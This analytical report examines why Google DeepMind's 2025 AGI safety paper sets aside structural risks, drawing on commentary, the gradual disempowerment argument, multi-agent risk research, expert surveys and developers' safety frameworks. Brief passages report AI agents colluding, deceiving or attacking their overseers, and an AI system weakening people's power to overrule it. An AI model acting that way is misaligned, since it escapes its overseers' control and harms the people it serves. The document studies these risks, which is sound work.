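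Rohin Shah, who now heads AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, spoke more broadly to 80,000 Hours and stressed that his opinions were his alone. He expects that AI systems able to speed up AI development will speed up alignment research about as much, because the work is so similar. He is less hopeful about governance, which takes different skills that AI systems might lack, and many people who work in governance might not want to use them. He said that speeding up governance work is one of the two things he would turn to if he had to change career.

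The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, asked which problems only national governments could handle. Shah had no concrete examples, but he thought it would be "so shocking" if there weren't any, and he admitted that he didn't really know what to do about the problem. Although he was talking about governance in general, his remarks make it hard to believe that he, the paper's first author, thinks institutional problems are unimportant. They suggest that he sees them mostly as work for people in other jobs. Yet a developer could presumably do something about one of his worries, that AI systems will lack the skills for governance work.

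## How have commentators read the exclusion?

Most commentators on the 2025 paper did not mention that it leaves out structural risks. The few who did took the exclusion as a limit on what the paper covers, and none called it a dismissal. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, discussed the exclusion in the most detail. He approved of it, although he thinks these risks could cause humanity to lose control of its future.

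### Mowshowitz's review

In *Google Lays Out Its Safety Plans* (2025), Mowshowitz describes the paper's four areas as "a taxonomy of fault". The user is at fault in misuse, and the AI system is at fault in misalignment (on purpose) and mistakes (by accident). With structural risks, he writes, "nothing is ever anyone's fault per se". This reading is close to the paper's overview diagram. Mowshowitz thinks fault is an imperfect way to sort risks, because knowing who is to blame for a harm isn't enough to know how best to prevent it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe had a similar reason for asking what would have to change.

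Mowshowitz's main objection to the categories concerns a person who relies on an AI system a little more each year until they have lost control of their own life. He calls this the Whispering Earring problem, after a story about an earring whose advice is so good that its wearers stop thinking for themselves, and describes it as gradual disempowerment involving only one person. Nobody has misused the system, it isn't misaligned, and none of its answers need be wrong. Shah and colleagues would class the case as a structural risk, a category he thinks "importantly misses the single-agent case".

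He has a point under the first of the paper's two definitions, which depends on interactions between several parties. This case involves one user and one system, and an assistant that left some of the thinking to its user might well prevent the harm. The second definition fits better, because nobody intends the harm and it builds up slowly. Either way, a developer could probably do more about this case than about most others on the paper's list, so it is an odd one to exclude on the ground that structural risks are hard for a developer to address.

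Another gap Mowshowitz finds is human error. People will sometimes ask for the wrong thing, and an obedient AI system will do it. The paper's area for mistakes covers only those the AI system makes, and he suggests widening it. Even so, he thinks the four areas miss none of the big questions "if all four are considered fully", though Shah and colleagues plan for only two of them.

He is generous about that choice. Under the heading "That's Not My Department", he writes that not all of these problems need to be Google's responsibility, and that one document needn't fully cover even those that are. He says Google can identify some problems but isn't in a position to solve them, and that it "doesn't get to Do Governance". He calls it virtuous to lay out the whole problem and then say which parts one is working on. He repeats the praise when he reaches structural risks, adding that Google disclaims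 them "at least in the context of this document".

Mowshowitz therefore accepts the exclusion on two grounds. One is that a document doesn't have to cover everything. The other is that somebody else must act, because Google lacks the power, and perhaps the right, to solve the problem. Even so, he plainly doesn't think the risk is small. He argues that a world full of superintelligent AI agents would by default soon have no place for human decisions, even if each agent mostly did what its user asked. People would have to solve alignment and then also build a stable arrangement that was good for them. In an earlier post, *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, he called gradual disempowerment "a major part of the problem" and said he knew of no good proposed solutions. He seems to forgive Google for having no plan partly because he doesn't think anyone has one.

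He would have liked the paper to give more examples of tragedies of the commons, such as many AI systems each doing a tiny amount of ecological damage until the planet is uninhabitable. He also doubts that all of its examples belong on the list, since loss of trust and misinformation sound to him like mistakes or misuse.

Two of Mowshowitz's own remarks make his approval of the exclusion look too easy. He thinks that Google, given its position, could plausibly strengthen everyone's defences against cyberattacks. The paper lists the balance between attack and defence as a structural risk, so by his own account at least one such risk is partly Google's to address. He is also much stricter about the paper's exclusion of research that would take many years to produce results. There he asks who else would do the work and concludes that universities are too slow, too short of resources and too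 averse to risk, but he doesn't ask who else would work on structural risks.

### News reports, newsletters and a podcast

Journalists covered the paper within days. Axios' *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* (2025), The Decoder's *Google Deepmind says AGI might outthink humans by 2030* (2025) and Nolan's *Google DeepMind 145-page paper predicts AGI will match human skills by 2030* (2025), published in Fortune, summarised it for general readers. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, discussed it in his newsletter, *Import AI 407* (2025). A LessWrong user posted notes that were mostly quotations from it, and Filan interviewed its co-author Samuel Albanie for more than an hour.

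| Commentator | Space given to structural risks | Reports the exclusion? | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mowshowitz | One section of a long review, with remarks elsewhere | Yes | Scope limitation, and others must act |
| LessWrong user's notes | One entry | Yes, with the paper's reasons | Scope limitation |
| The Decoder | A mention in an image caption | Partly, as a "current focus" on other areas | Scope limitation, by implication |
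| Axios | One line | No | None |
| Nolan | One clause | No | None |
| Clark | A two-word description | No | None |
| Filan and Albanie | None by name | No | None |

The LessWrong notes come closest to the paper's position. They quote both reasons from the extended abstract and keep the qualification that much of the technical work will help. The Decoder's use of "current" suggests that Google DeepMind will turn to the other areas later, but the paper contains no such commitment.

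Axios reported that Google examines the concerns in "each category" and "offers ways to reduce the risks", including policy changes and shifts in society. That is wrong about structural risks, for which the paper has no plan. Clark similarly describes an overview of each risk together with "a detailed set of interventions", but all his examples come from misuse and misalignment. He compares the approach to defences against COVID, which layered imperfect measures like slices of Swiss cheese so that they covered one another's holes. The comparison fits the plan against misuse, but Shah and colleagues propose no such layers against structural risks. Most of Clark's remaining comment is about misalignment, and he imagines Ford publishing a paper on the risk that its cars might decide to run over crowds.

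Google DeepMind probably encouraged this impression, since its announcement called the approach comprehensive and didn't mention the exclusion. But the paper's opening summary states the exclusion, so a journalist could have learned of it without reading as far as Section 4.4.

Shane Legg, another co-author, came closer to the subject. He told Axios that AI "can and should be regulated", and that the paper's message was neither that one simple step would make everything fine nor that "there's nothing you can do". Since he holds this view of AGI in general, he probably doesn't think structural risks are hopeless. But he was talking about the whole problem, and regulation is a job for governments.

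Ryan Whitwam's report for Ars Technica also reached readers through other sites. Slashdot's *DeepMind Details All the Ways AGI Could Wreck the World* reprinted a passage in which Whitwam credits the paper with suggestions for reducing the four types of risk. Readers who saw only that passage could believe that Google has a plan for structural risks. ITC.ua (2025), a Ukrainian technology site that drew on his report, said structural risks are "the most difficult to counteract", which could suggest that hardly anything would help. Shah and colleagues make a narrower claim about who has the power to act, that these risks are much harder *for an AI developer* to address.

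The critics in Nolan's report object to other things. Anthony Aguirre, executive director of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety non-profit, praised the effort but said that "much more is needed". He warns of social and political upheaval, but his argument that superhuman systems could rapidly improve themselves, and that nobody yet knows how to control them, is closer to misalignment than to structural risk. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, thinks AGI is too loosely defined to evaluate scientifically. A Google spokesperson told Fortune that the approach can work with more than one definition. Nolan also cites Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who doubts that AI based on today's language models can match human intelligence in all areas.

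Sandra Wachter, a researcher at Oxford, raised a harm that Shah and colleagues class as structural. AiNews quotes her warning that people use chatbots to find out what is true, and so risk believing false answers that sound convincing. Section 4.4 of the paper raises much the same worry, that people may no longer know what to trust. Wachter doesn't call the problem structural in the quoted remark or object that Google leaves it out, so the remark isn't evidence of her view on the exclusion. Commentators also draw the boundary between misuse and structural risk in different places. The Decoder gives the spread of disinformation as an example of misuse, and Mowshowitz wonders whether misinformation belongs there too.

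Filan's silence is more surprising, because he questioned a co-author closely about what the categories include. He accurately summarised the paper as being mostly about misuse and misalignment, and much of the discussion that followed was about those two. He did say that people who work on AI safety may think too little about societal readiness, and suggested that companies might do most for it by releasing their models, because the public then learns what AI can do. Albanie agreed that this was one of the most effective ways to make society readier, though he saw trade-offs. They were discussing how a developer's decisions affect a whole society, yet neither connected this with the risks that the paper leaves out.

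### Has anyone called it a dismissal?

No commentator appears to have discussed the exclusion directly in print. The two groups with the most reason to do so were researchers on gradual disempowerment, a subject that Shah and colleagues name and then set aside, and critics who think technical safety work neglects harm to society. Both have made general complaints that would apply to the paper, but they don't seem to have criticized it specifically.

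Readers who distrusted the paper mostly doubted that the company was sincere. One commenter on Mowshowitz's review wondered whether to ignore such documents as "non-binding PR", since they never recommend anything drastically at odds with racing ahead. Another replied that the documents can still matter, because they make strange-sounding concerns respectable enough for governments to consider. By that argument, Shah and colleagues did some good just by naming gradual disempowerment in a Google paper.

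The authors' summary on LessWrong drew similar comments, about what the plan covers rather than what it excludes. One reader thought that safety at Google DeepMind depended more on whether its leaders would accept moderate costs than on the quality of the safety team's plans. Another asked whether the company would halt research if it couldn't make a robust safety case, and whether the safety team could veto a release. A long exchange concerned amplified oversight, the use of AI systems to help people judge the work of other AI systems.

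Commentators' silence about the exclusion is only weak evidence for the scope-limitation reading. Much of the press hadn't noticed the exclusion, and people who expect little from a company's plan aren't shocked by a gap in it. Still, the silence suggests that the wording is less dismissive than it might look in isolation. Mowshowitz and the LessWrong user both reported the exclusion, and neither took "much harder for an AI developer to address" to mean that a developer can do nothing.

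### Kulveit's "shell games"

The criticism that applies most strongly to the exclusion predates it. Jan Kulveit is a lead author of *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which calls for both technical research and governance. In February 2025, two months before Shah and colleagues published the Google DeepMind paper, he wrote a post called *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches* about the ways people had avoided the disempowerment argument during a year and a half of conversations. He described the post as a subjective account and said he didn't mean it as criticism.

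Kulveit compares responses to gradual disempowerment to a shell game, in which a swindler hides a pea under one of three shells and moves them so that it is never under the one the player picks. He took the comparison from another writer on alignment, who had used it for plans in which the hard part always happens somewhere other than the component under discussion. In Kulveit's version, people move the burden from one institution to the next. If he says automation could take away people's economic power, they answer that the state will redistribute the income. If he says a state that no longer depends on people's work and taxes may stop responding to them, they answer that culture and democratic institutions will prevent it. If he says culture may also drift away from human interests once human minds no longer carry it, they look for an answer in economics or governance again.

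Each answer is reasonable on its own, because states do regulate economies and culture does influence states. But the falling need for people weakens economies, states and culture at once, and each answer puts more strain on whichever of them is relied on last. Kulveit met this pattern most often among specialists in one of the three, whose methods rest on assumptions that gradual disempowerment would undermine.

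Leaving structural risks out because they often need "new norms or institutions" looks a little like this game. It makes the developer's part seem small by giving most of the work to institutions, which Kulveit expects to weaken. Mowshowitz does something similar when he leaves some of the problems to "Future Earth". But the people Kulveit describes reassure themselves that somebody else will deal with the problem, while Shah and colleagues write only that the risks often need new institutions, not that anyone will build them. The comparison better fits a reader who concludes from the exclusion that governments are dealing with these risks.

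Another answer, which Kulveit heard mostly from alignment researchers, was that either aligned AI systems would solve the problem later or humanity was doomed anyway. He asked in reply whom those systems would be aligned to. Powerful companies or governments will probably build the most capable ones, and by then weaker AI systems will already have made people less important to them. An AI system that faithfully serves such an organisation won't necessarily protect everyone else.

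Kulveit also suggests a motive. He thinks it isn't in an AI company's interest for its researchers to look too deeply into gradual disempowerment, because the companies grew out of worries about power and the technical dangers of AGI, and made their plans accordingly. His example is *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. It describes progress in biology in some detail, but Kulveit finds other topics missing or "extremely vague", above all what happens to people once the economy no longer needs their work. On that point he quotes Amodei's remark that society will need a broader conversation about how to organise the economy. The 2025 paper is similarly uneven, with long chapters on misuse and misalignment and about a page on structural risks, but any paper on technical safety might look like this, so it is poor evidence of the same motive. Kulveit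 blames institutional pressures, not individual researchers, and ends by admitting that he doesn't know what is going on.

If Kulveit is right, a developer could leave out structural risks without deliberately limiting its scope or believing that engineering is useless against them. Its staff may leave the subject alone because nothing in their work rewards them for taking it up. One researcher who replied to the post described something close to this. They had plenty of ideas about technical alignment but didn't know what to do about gradual disempowerment, and noticed "an impulse to dismiss away" the concern to justify carrying on. They still thought it sensible to carry on because their work was going well, but suggested that some others in the field consider taking up the problem.

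### A simpler explanation

Other commenters on Kulveit's post thought he was overcomplicating things. One argued that most people hear a short summary, think it is wrong, and don't trust its author enough to study the details. The commenter had done the same, stopping after the executive summary. The author, they said, will usually think such people are turning away for bad reasons. The commenter expected power to be more concentrated and AI to advance faster than in Kulveit's scenario, and doubted society would keep its present structure for long without some violent disruption. They said they held these opinions weakly.

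Another commenter argued that people have little time to read and most grand theories about AI and civilisation are bad, so it makes sense to dismiss a new one quickly. This commenter predicted that making the arguments 50 per cent better would win few extra supporters, while a recommendation from somebody very prestigious would win many. Someone else found risks of this kind vague and thought other risks were more obviously real and easier to start working on. They asked for detailed examples of what a state might look like in five years, or what cheap AI labour would do to a democracy.

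Kulveit replied that he was writing about people who do engage with the argument, and that most people ignore most arguments anyway. Another commenter defended him, arguing that the shell game can be described without guessing anyone's motives. If each specialist assumes another field will solve the problem, nobody works on it, whatever they privately believe.

The sceptical reply is probably right about many readers, and it suggests that a writer might leave out a risk because they think it unlikely. But Shah and colleagues don't give that reason. They cite Kulveit and his co-authors, predict what kind of approach the problem will need, and then set the problem aside. The comment about risks that are ready to work on fits them better. They prefer measures that a developer can quickly add to its existing training, and Mowshowitz, for one, knew of no good solution of any kind to gradual disempowerment.

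## Are structural risks really beyond technical work?

The dismissal reading depends on the claim that nothing developers do to their systems can reduce structural risks. People can easily but mistakenly infer this from weaker claims, such as that these risks come from competition and politics, or that engineers will never eliminate them alone.

Dismissing a risk as beyond technical work would be justified only if technical work could not reduce the harm. It is not enough that the risk has a non-technical cause or that technical work alone cannot remove it. Bank fraud, for example, has a human cause and no software will end it, but banks still prevent a good deal of it by asking for a PIN.

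### The gradual disempowerment argument

Gradual disempowerment is a good test of whether structural risks are beyond technical work, because it seems to be the one engineers could do least about. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) sets out the argument for this risk in six steps.

They start by observing that economies, cultures and states give people much of what they want, although nothing guarantees it. Someone in a rich country can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas, most of them just earning a living, have a reason to supply it.

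Their second step is to argue that these systems work for people partly because people control them deliberately, through voting, strikes and choices about what to buy, and partly because the systems depend on people. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence matters more, though it is hard to notice because nobody has ever lived without it. Labour receives about 60 per cent of American GDP, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 per cent, so an economy that ignored people would lose its workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate. Even a vicious ideology tends to die out if it ruins the communities that believe in it.

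The third step is that AI could end this dependence. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic and left people the more complex work around them, but AI may do the complex work too. Most money would then no longer go to households as wages. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens, much like some governments funded by oil revenue now.

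Fourth, some incentives already reward harming people, and AI systems would follow them more effectively. For example, companies have used testing and recommendation algorithms to make online content more addictive, and AI could find people's weaknesses faster.

The fifth step is that one system may not fix the problems in another, which is the argument behind Kulveit's "shell games". For example, companies that grow rich by replacing workers can use the money to lobby for laws that make them even richer.

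If all three systems drift together, people lose the power to command resources or influence events. In a milder version, people stay comfortable and the economy grows, but more and more of it serves purposes that nobody chose. In a worse version, AI systems use land and energy so profitably that people can't afford enough of either to live. Kulveit and colleagues call the loss of power an existential catastrophe because they think it could be permanent.

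The argument depends most on the third step, because it requires AI that can replace people in nearly every role. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this scenario and a similar one, points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled, or if courts, unions and customers kept people in important roles, the later steps would be much less convincing. The oil states are also an imperfect precedent, since their police and armies still consist of people.

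### Why aligning each system isn't enough

Suppose that every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted. A haulage company replaces its dispatchers with a system that plans routes well, and its competitors have to do the same. The tax office automates its audits. A ministry uses AI to draft regulations, which become so complicated that companies need AI to read them. No system has deceived anyone or exceeded its instructions, but the dispatchers have lost their income and their power to strike, the tax office has fewer officials who could object to an unfair policy, and voters can no longer follow the regulations.

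Nobody built a system to protect what these people lost, and better training would only make the route planner better at planning routes. Kulveit and colleagues write that society can drift away from human interests even while each AI system "successfully follows the local specification of its goals".

Success at alignment could even make structural risks worse. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments would want to automate their work partly because AI systems, if successfully controlled, don't build up power of their own or challenge authority out of personal conviction. This would appeal to a government that fears its soldiers may refuse an order. But the possibility of refusal now helps protect the public, so perfect obedience would remove a safeguard.

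### The case that technical work cannot help

This gives people who defend dismissing structural risks a better argument than the familiar point that the causes are social. They can say that reliability persuades companies and governments to hand work over to AI, so safety researchers who make individual systems trustworthy would speed up the handover that gradual disempowerment consists of.

They can add that engineers have no clear target. Kulveit and colleagues admit that researchers still need a way to distinguish AI that helps people do more from AI that pushes them aside. A doctor who always accepts an AI system's diagnosis might be an example of either. Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that more direct democracy would necessarily serve people better in the long run, since it would leave the state more exposed to harmful shifts in culture. Shah and colleagues' point that a solution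 may need political debate applies fully here.

Competition can undo any fix that puts those who adopt it at a disadvantage. If a developer designs its assistant to leave important decisions to people, this slows its customers down, and some switch to a rival's faster product. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to weaken laws that limit AI too, because the more value a rule sacrifices, the more companies gain by evading it. They also worry that countries that limit AI will end up weaker than those where people have lost the most influence. They expect such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps.

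*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also supports this side. It traces a path from capable AI, through widespread use, to people who lose their jobs and can't afford basic necessities. It places much of the risk management "downstream", in managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met, which is work for governments and employers.

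These are serious arguments, but they mostly show that engineers didn't cause the problem and can't solve it completely. A temporary fix still reduces harm while it lasts. Disagreement about the goal matters only in contested cases, and preventing a permanent loss of human control is hardly a contested goal.

The argument about reliability is harder to answer. Still, if obedient AI makes the harm worse, then how a developer trains its systems affects the harm. A developer could train a model sold to police forces to refuse plainly unlawful orders, as an officer should. A government might then buy a more obedient model from another developer, which is the competition problem again, but the training would still make a difference wherever the stricter model was used.

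### What technical work can contribute

The 2025 paper's first definition limits structural risks to harms that changing one person or one system would not have prevented. Defenders of dismissal might also appeal to this definition, but it allows that a single change could make a harm less likely, or that technical changes by twenty developers could together prevent it.

Kulveit and colleagues propose several measures that a developer could work on. One is testing how strongly models influence people's emotions, alongside the usual tests in science and mathematics. Another is monitoring how deployed models influence users. They also suggest requiring AI systems to produce work that people can understand, so that people can still navigate law and science without help. Finally, developers could build AI delegates that argue for a person's interests and work as fast as other AI systems.

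The proposals about understanding and delegates seem the most promising because they concern how people lose influence. In the ministry example, a drafting system trained to write regulations that citizens can read would keep it possible for citizens to object to them. An obvious weakness of delegates is that rich people and companies could afford better ones.

Measurement helps less directly because it doesn't prevent a loss of influence, but people can't respond to a loss they haven't noticed. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of GDP that goes to AI, the share of big company decisions made by AI systems, and the complexity of legislation. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) recommends similar work for armed forces, including forecasting from trends over time. Some of this work has begun. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), for example,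 looks for patterns of disempowerment in people's actual use of language models.

These measures are a research programme, and Kulveit and colleagues offer no evidence that any of them would work. They write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats outcomes as the joint result of AI systems, people, institutions, infrastructure and incentives, and describes technical alignment as addressing part of the problem, which seems about right.

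Disempowerment may also come about in a more technical way than Kulveit and colleagues suppose. In their account, competition among many systems drives the change. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that a single AI system could produce the same result without competitors or a bad goal. Even a system correctly given the goal of looking after people's welfare might rationally weaken people's power to overrule it, because that goal gives little weight to losing that power. If this is right, developers could reduce one form of the risk by changing a system's goal.

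### Harms between AI systems

The case for technical work is clearer when the harm comes from AI systems interacting with one another. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, catalogues these harms. Its more than forty authors include Jan Kulveit and Sébastien Krier, who also worked on the 2025 Google DeepMind paper, though authorship doesn't mean they endorse every claim.

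Hammond and colleagues distinguish three kinds of failure. AI agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may come into conflict, and agents that ought to compete, such as those that set prices for rival shops, may collude. They also describe seven conditions that make such failures more likely, including feedback loops and errors that spread through a network. Like Kulveit and colleagues, they warn that aligning each agent with its owner won't prevent conflict if the owners' interests clash.

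For each problem they suggest technical research. The table gives some examples, and its last column adds who would have to take part.

| Problem | Technical work that Hammond and colleagues suggest | Who would have to take part |
|---|---|---|
| Agents with different goals harm one another | Training agents to give each other incentives to cooperate | Several developers, unless one supplies all the agents |
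| Agents that should compete collude | Ways to detect and reduce collusion | Developers of the competing agents, and probably a regulator |
| One agent's error spreads to others | Simulating and monitoring networks of agents | Each developer for its own agents, then whoever runs the network |
| Agents set off feedback loops by reacting to one another | Monitoring and stabilising the whole system | Mostly whoever runs the market or network |
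| Agents attack or deceive one another | Secure ways for agents to interact, and tests of agents in groups | Developers who agree on a shared standard |

Most of the measures need cooperation, but a developer could begin several of them alone. Hammond and colleagues complain that developers build and test AI systems in isolation even though the systems will soon interact. A developer can test many agents together in its own laboratory. It has good reason to, because software is easy to copy and one company's model may run in millions of instances. A buyer's agent and a seller's agent could be copies of the same model and share the same faults.

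However, there is little evidence that these remedies work. Hammond and colleagues call them "promising directions" and describe their own assessment as preliminary. Researchers have trained agents to reward cooperation, for example, but have not yet scaled this up to the most advanced models. The three case studies in the report's appendix cover AI drivers that fail to coordinate, falsehoods and bias that spread through networks of AI systems, and agents that attack their overseers without prompting. These studies help to show that the problems are real, but they do not test the remedies.

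Even so, this is enough to refute the general claim that structural risks are beyond technical work. The harms come from interaction between systems, as the 2025 paper's first definition requires, and developers can test for them and try to train them away. Showing how well these measures work would take much better evidence. And preventing price-fixing between shopping agents would be little evidence that engineers could keep a government responsive to its citizens.

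### Is there plenty of time?

Shah and colleagues define structural risks as developing slowly enough to leave plenty of time, in principle, to counteract them, but they also think it plausible that AI will speed up its own development. A worked example shows how much faster development would have to become to use up that time.

Suppose a harmful shift, such as companies handing most of their decisions to AI, would take 12 years at today's pace, and a law to control it would take 5 years to pass. Lawmakers who started at once would finish with 7 years to spare. At four times that pace, the shift would take 3 years and the law would pass 2 years too late. At 2.4 times today's pace (12 divided by 5), the law would pass just as the shift finished.

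Lawmakers never start on the first day of the shift, so the last column below is based on them beginning after a third of it has happened.

| Pace of the shift | Length of the shift | Law begun at once | Law begun a third of the way through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 12 years | 7 years early | 3 years early |
| Twice today's | 6 years | 1 year early | 1 year late |
| Four times today's | 3 years | 2 years late | 3 years late |

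With that delay, the law comes too late if the pace is more than 1.6 times today's. The numbers are invented, but the pattern holds for any remedy that takes a fixed number of years. AI might help lawmakers work faster too. Suppose that 2 of the 5 years are research and drafting, which AI could do almost instantly, and that negotiation and votes still take the other 3. Even if lawmakers had begun on the first day, at four times today's pace the law would arrive only as the shift finished.

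A technical remedy could be ready sooner. If a developer needed six months to retrain its models, it would still have two and a half years to spare at the fastest pace in the table. Acceleration therefore strengthens the case for preparing even partial technical measures against structural risks, because they may be all that is available while laws catch up. Shah and colleagues' plan to have AI do more of the safety work also suits technical remedies best, because these depend on research. Shah and colleagues expect that AI capabilities won't jump suddenly, which would give some warning but wouldn't guarantee any particular number of years.

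Shah and colleagues describe a growth model with a simple test for whether such a speed-up would happen. In the model, λ measures how much extra research effort speeds up progress, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, progress keeps accelerating when λ/β is greater than 1, because each improvement speeds up research more than it makes new ideas harder to find.

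Shah and colleagues cite estimates by Erdil and colleagues, who put the ratio at 0.83 for computer chess, the field with the best data, with a standard error of 0.15. In four other fields the median estimate was above 1, but not by a statistically significant margin. The model leaves out the need for experiments, which would slow progress, and growth in computing power, which would speed it up. Shah and colleagues conclude only that runaway progress is plausible.

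The example above also assumes that fast progress in AI research would change society equally fast, which need not be true. Shah and colleagues cite economists who disagree widely about this. Acemoglu expected AI to add no more than 0.9 per cent to American GDP over ten years. Davidson's median estimate was that AI would take three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of cognitive work to being able to do nearly all of it. But a company may take much longer to start using a system than a laboratory takes to build it.

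A slow shift can also be hard to notice. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. Workers would have little reason to complain until late in the process. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* warns that the armed forces might fail to detect a loss of human control until people had already given up their authority.

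The people who would have to respond to structural risks may also become less able to do so. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) models how institutions lose the capacity to govern as they come to rely on AI. In the model, institutions without countermeasures pass the point of no return in 15 to 20 years. Standard safeguards, such as ways for people to contest decisions, delay this to between 25 and 35 years but don't prevent it. These figures are model outputs, not measurements. Because the safeguards depend on the same human capacity that is declining, institutions would get less done each year, even though 15 years would normally be plenty of time to pass a law.

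Shah and colleagues could reply that acceleration is only one possibility, and that a shift too fast to counteract wouldn't be structural by their second definition. But then such a shift, like the nuclear deterrence example, might fit none of the paper's four areas.

### How serious do experts think these risks are?

Shah and colleagues leave open whether structural risks are severe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on this from a Delphi study, in which experts answer a survey anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. Of the 272 experts recruited from 37 countries, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025.

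The experts considered 24 risks over the following five years. For each risk in their own field, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the global collapse of democracy. They gave one set of estimates assuming that governments and organisations carried on as usual, and another assuming that governments and organisations made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks.

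The 24 categories did not include "structural risk". The closest were competitive dynamics (races between developers or states), power centralisation, governance failure, inequality and unemployment, and risks from interaction between AI agents. The table compares two of these with three risks that fall mainly under the 2025 paper's plans for misuse and misalignment.

| Risk | Experts who rated it | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with pragmatic measures |
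|---|---|---|---|
| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Misalignment | 125 | about 17% | 9% |

On these figures, the structural risks are in the same range as the risks Google DeepMind's researchers chose to plan for. With pragmatic measures, the experts thought a catastrophe from power centralisation slightly more likely than one from misalignment. Their estimate for inequality and unemployment also stayed at 11 per cent. The differences are too small to rank the risks, since the 95 per cent confidence interval for power centralisation under business as usual runs from 12.1 to 24.8 per cent.

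Competitive dynamics had one of the largest falls, about 10 percentage points, so the experts apparently thought that people could do quite a lot about races. But they could have had laws, treaties or technical work in mind, because Saeri and colleagues deliberately left the scenario vague.

There are good reasons to treat the percentages as rough. Specialists tend to give higher odds of disaster than people with a record of accurate forecasting, and specialists who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. Forecasting tournaments that defined catastrophe much more strictly, for example as 800 million deaths, produced estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030. A loss of $100 billion may also fall well short of what Shah and colleagues mean by significant harm to humanity.

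The five-year horizon is poorly suited to slow risks, since a loss of influence that takes 20 years might look mild in the first five. Saeri and colleagues add that experts may find it easier to imagine a security disaster than a gradual social change. Both problems could make the figures for structural risks too low compared with those for other risks.

Saeri and colleagues did not ask which remedies would work, so the ratings don't show whether technical work would help. In their discussion, they trace much of the remaining risk to economies of scale and to feedback between commercial and political power. Citing the gradual disempowerment argument, they conclude that these are "not risks that model-level technical safeguards can resolve" and would leave them to competition policy, labour protections and governance. One expert similarly wrote that power centralisation is "difficult to reverse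 through technical interventions alone". Both remarks are compatible with technical work reducing the harm. When asked who was responsible for addressing the 24 risks, the experts gave their highest ratings for most of them to governance bodies and the developers of general-purpose AI.

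## How do other developers state what they leave out?

Most other developers explain their exclusions less fully than Google DeepMind does. OpenAI has published criteria for choosing which risks to track and deals with some of the others elsewhere. Anthropic limits its policy to catastrophic risks, and most other companies give hardly any reasons. None of these developers justifies its exclusions by claiming that technical work cannot reduce structural risks.

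These companies state their exclusions, if at all, in frontier safety frameworks, which are published rules for testing their strongest models for dangerous capabilities and acting on the results. Unlike the 2025 paper, which is a research plan, a framework contains commitments, so a company that leaves a risk out of its framework has promised nothing about it there. In California, a large developer that breaks its own framework can face a fine of up to $1 million per violation, which is a reason to make fewer commitments.

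### What the frameworks cover

The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. Most of these frameworks cover the same few risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that nine of the 12 companies it studied monitor two to four kinds of risk, usually cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI systems.

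The international report sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The risks that the frameworks usually list fit the first two groups. The third group includes effects on the labour market and on human autonomy, which are similar to several of the 2025 paper's structural risks and have no obvious place on the frameworks' list.

Bengio and colleagues limited their report to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, but they still included jobs and autonomy. Companies could therefore cover these topics even if their frameworks concern only new dangers from the most capable models. Bengio and colleagues left out topics such as bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, and explained that the report should complement wider assessments, including one by a United Nations scientific panel. This is a clear scope limitation because they gave a reason that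 concerns the report itself and named another group that is assessing the broader concerns.

### OpenAI's five criteria

The most explicit rule for choosing risks is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), whose second version dates from April of that year. OpenAI closely tracks a capability, testing for it before release and preparing safeguards, if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

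- Plausible: there is an identifiable causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests of capabilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm could mean death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
- Net new: nobody could cause the same harm, at the same scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021.
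- Instantaneous or irremediable: once the outcome occurs, people feel the severe harm immediately, or no feasible measure could put it right.

Three areas qualify. They are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning AI that speeds up AI research.

The fifth criterion excludes only harms that are both slow and repairable, because it joins its two conditions with "or". A harm that people feel at once meets it even if they can repair the damage later, and a slow harm meets it if nobody can repair the damage.

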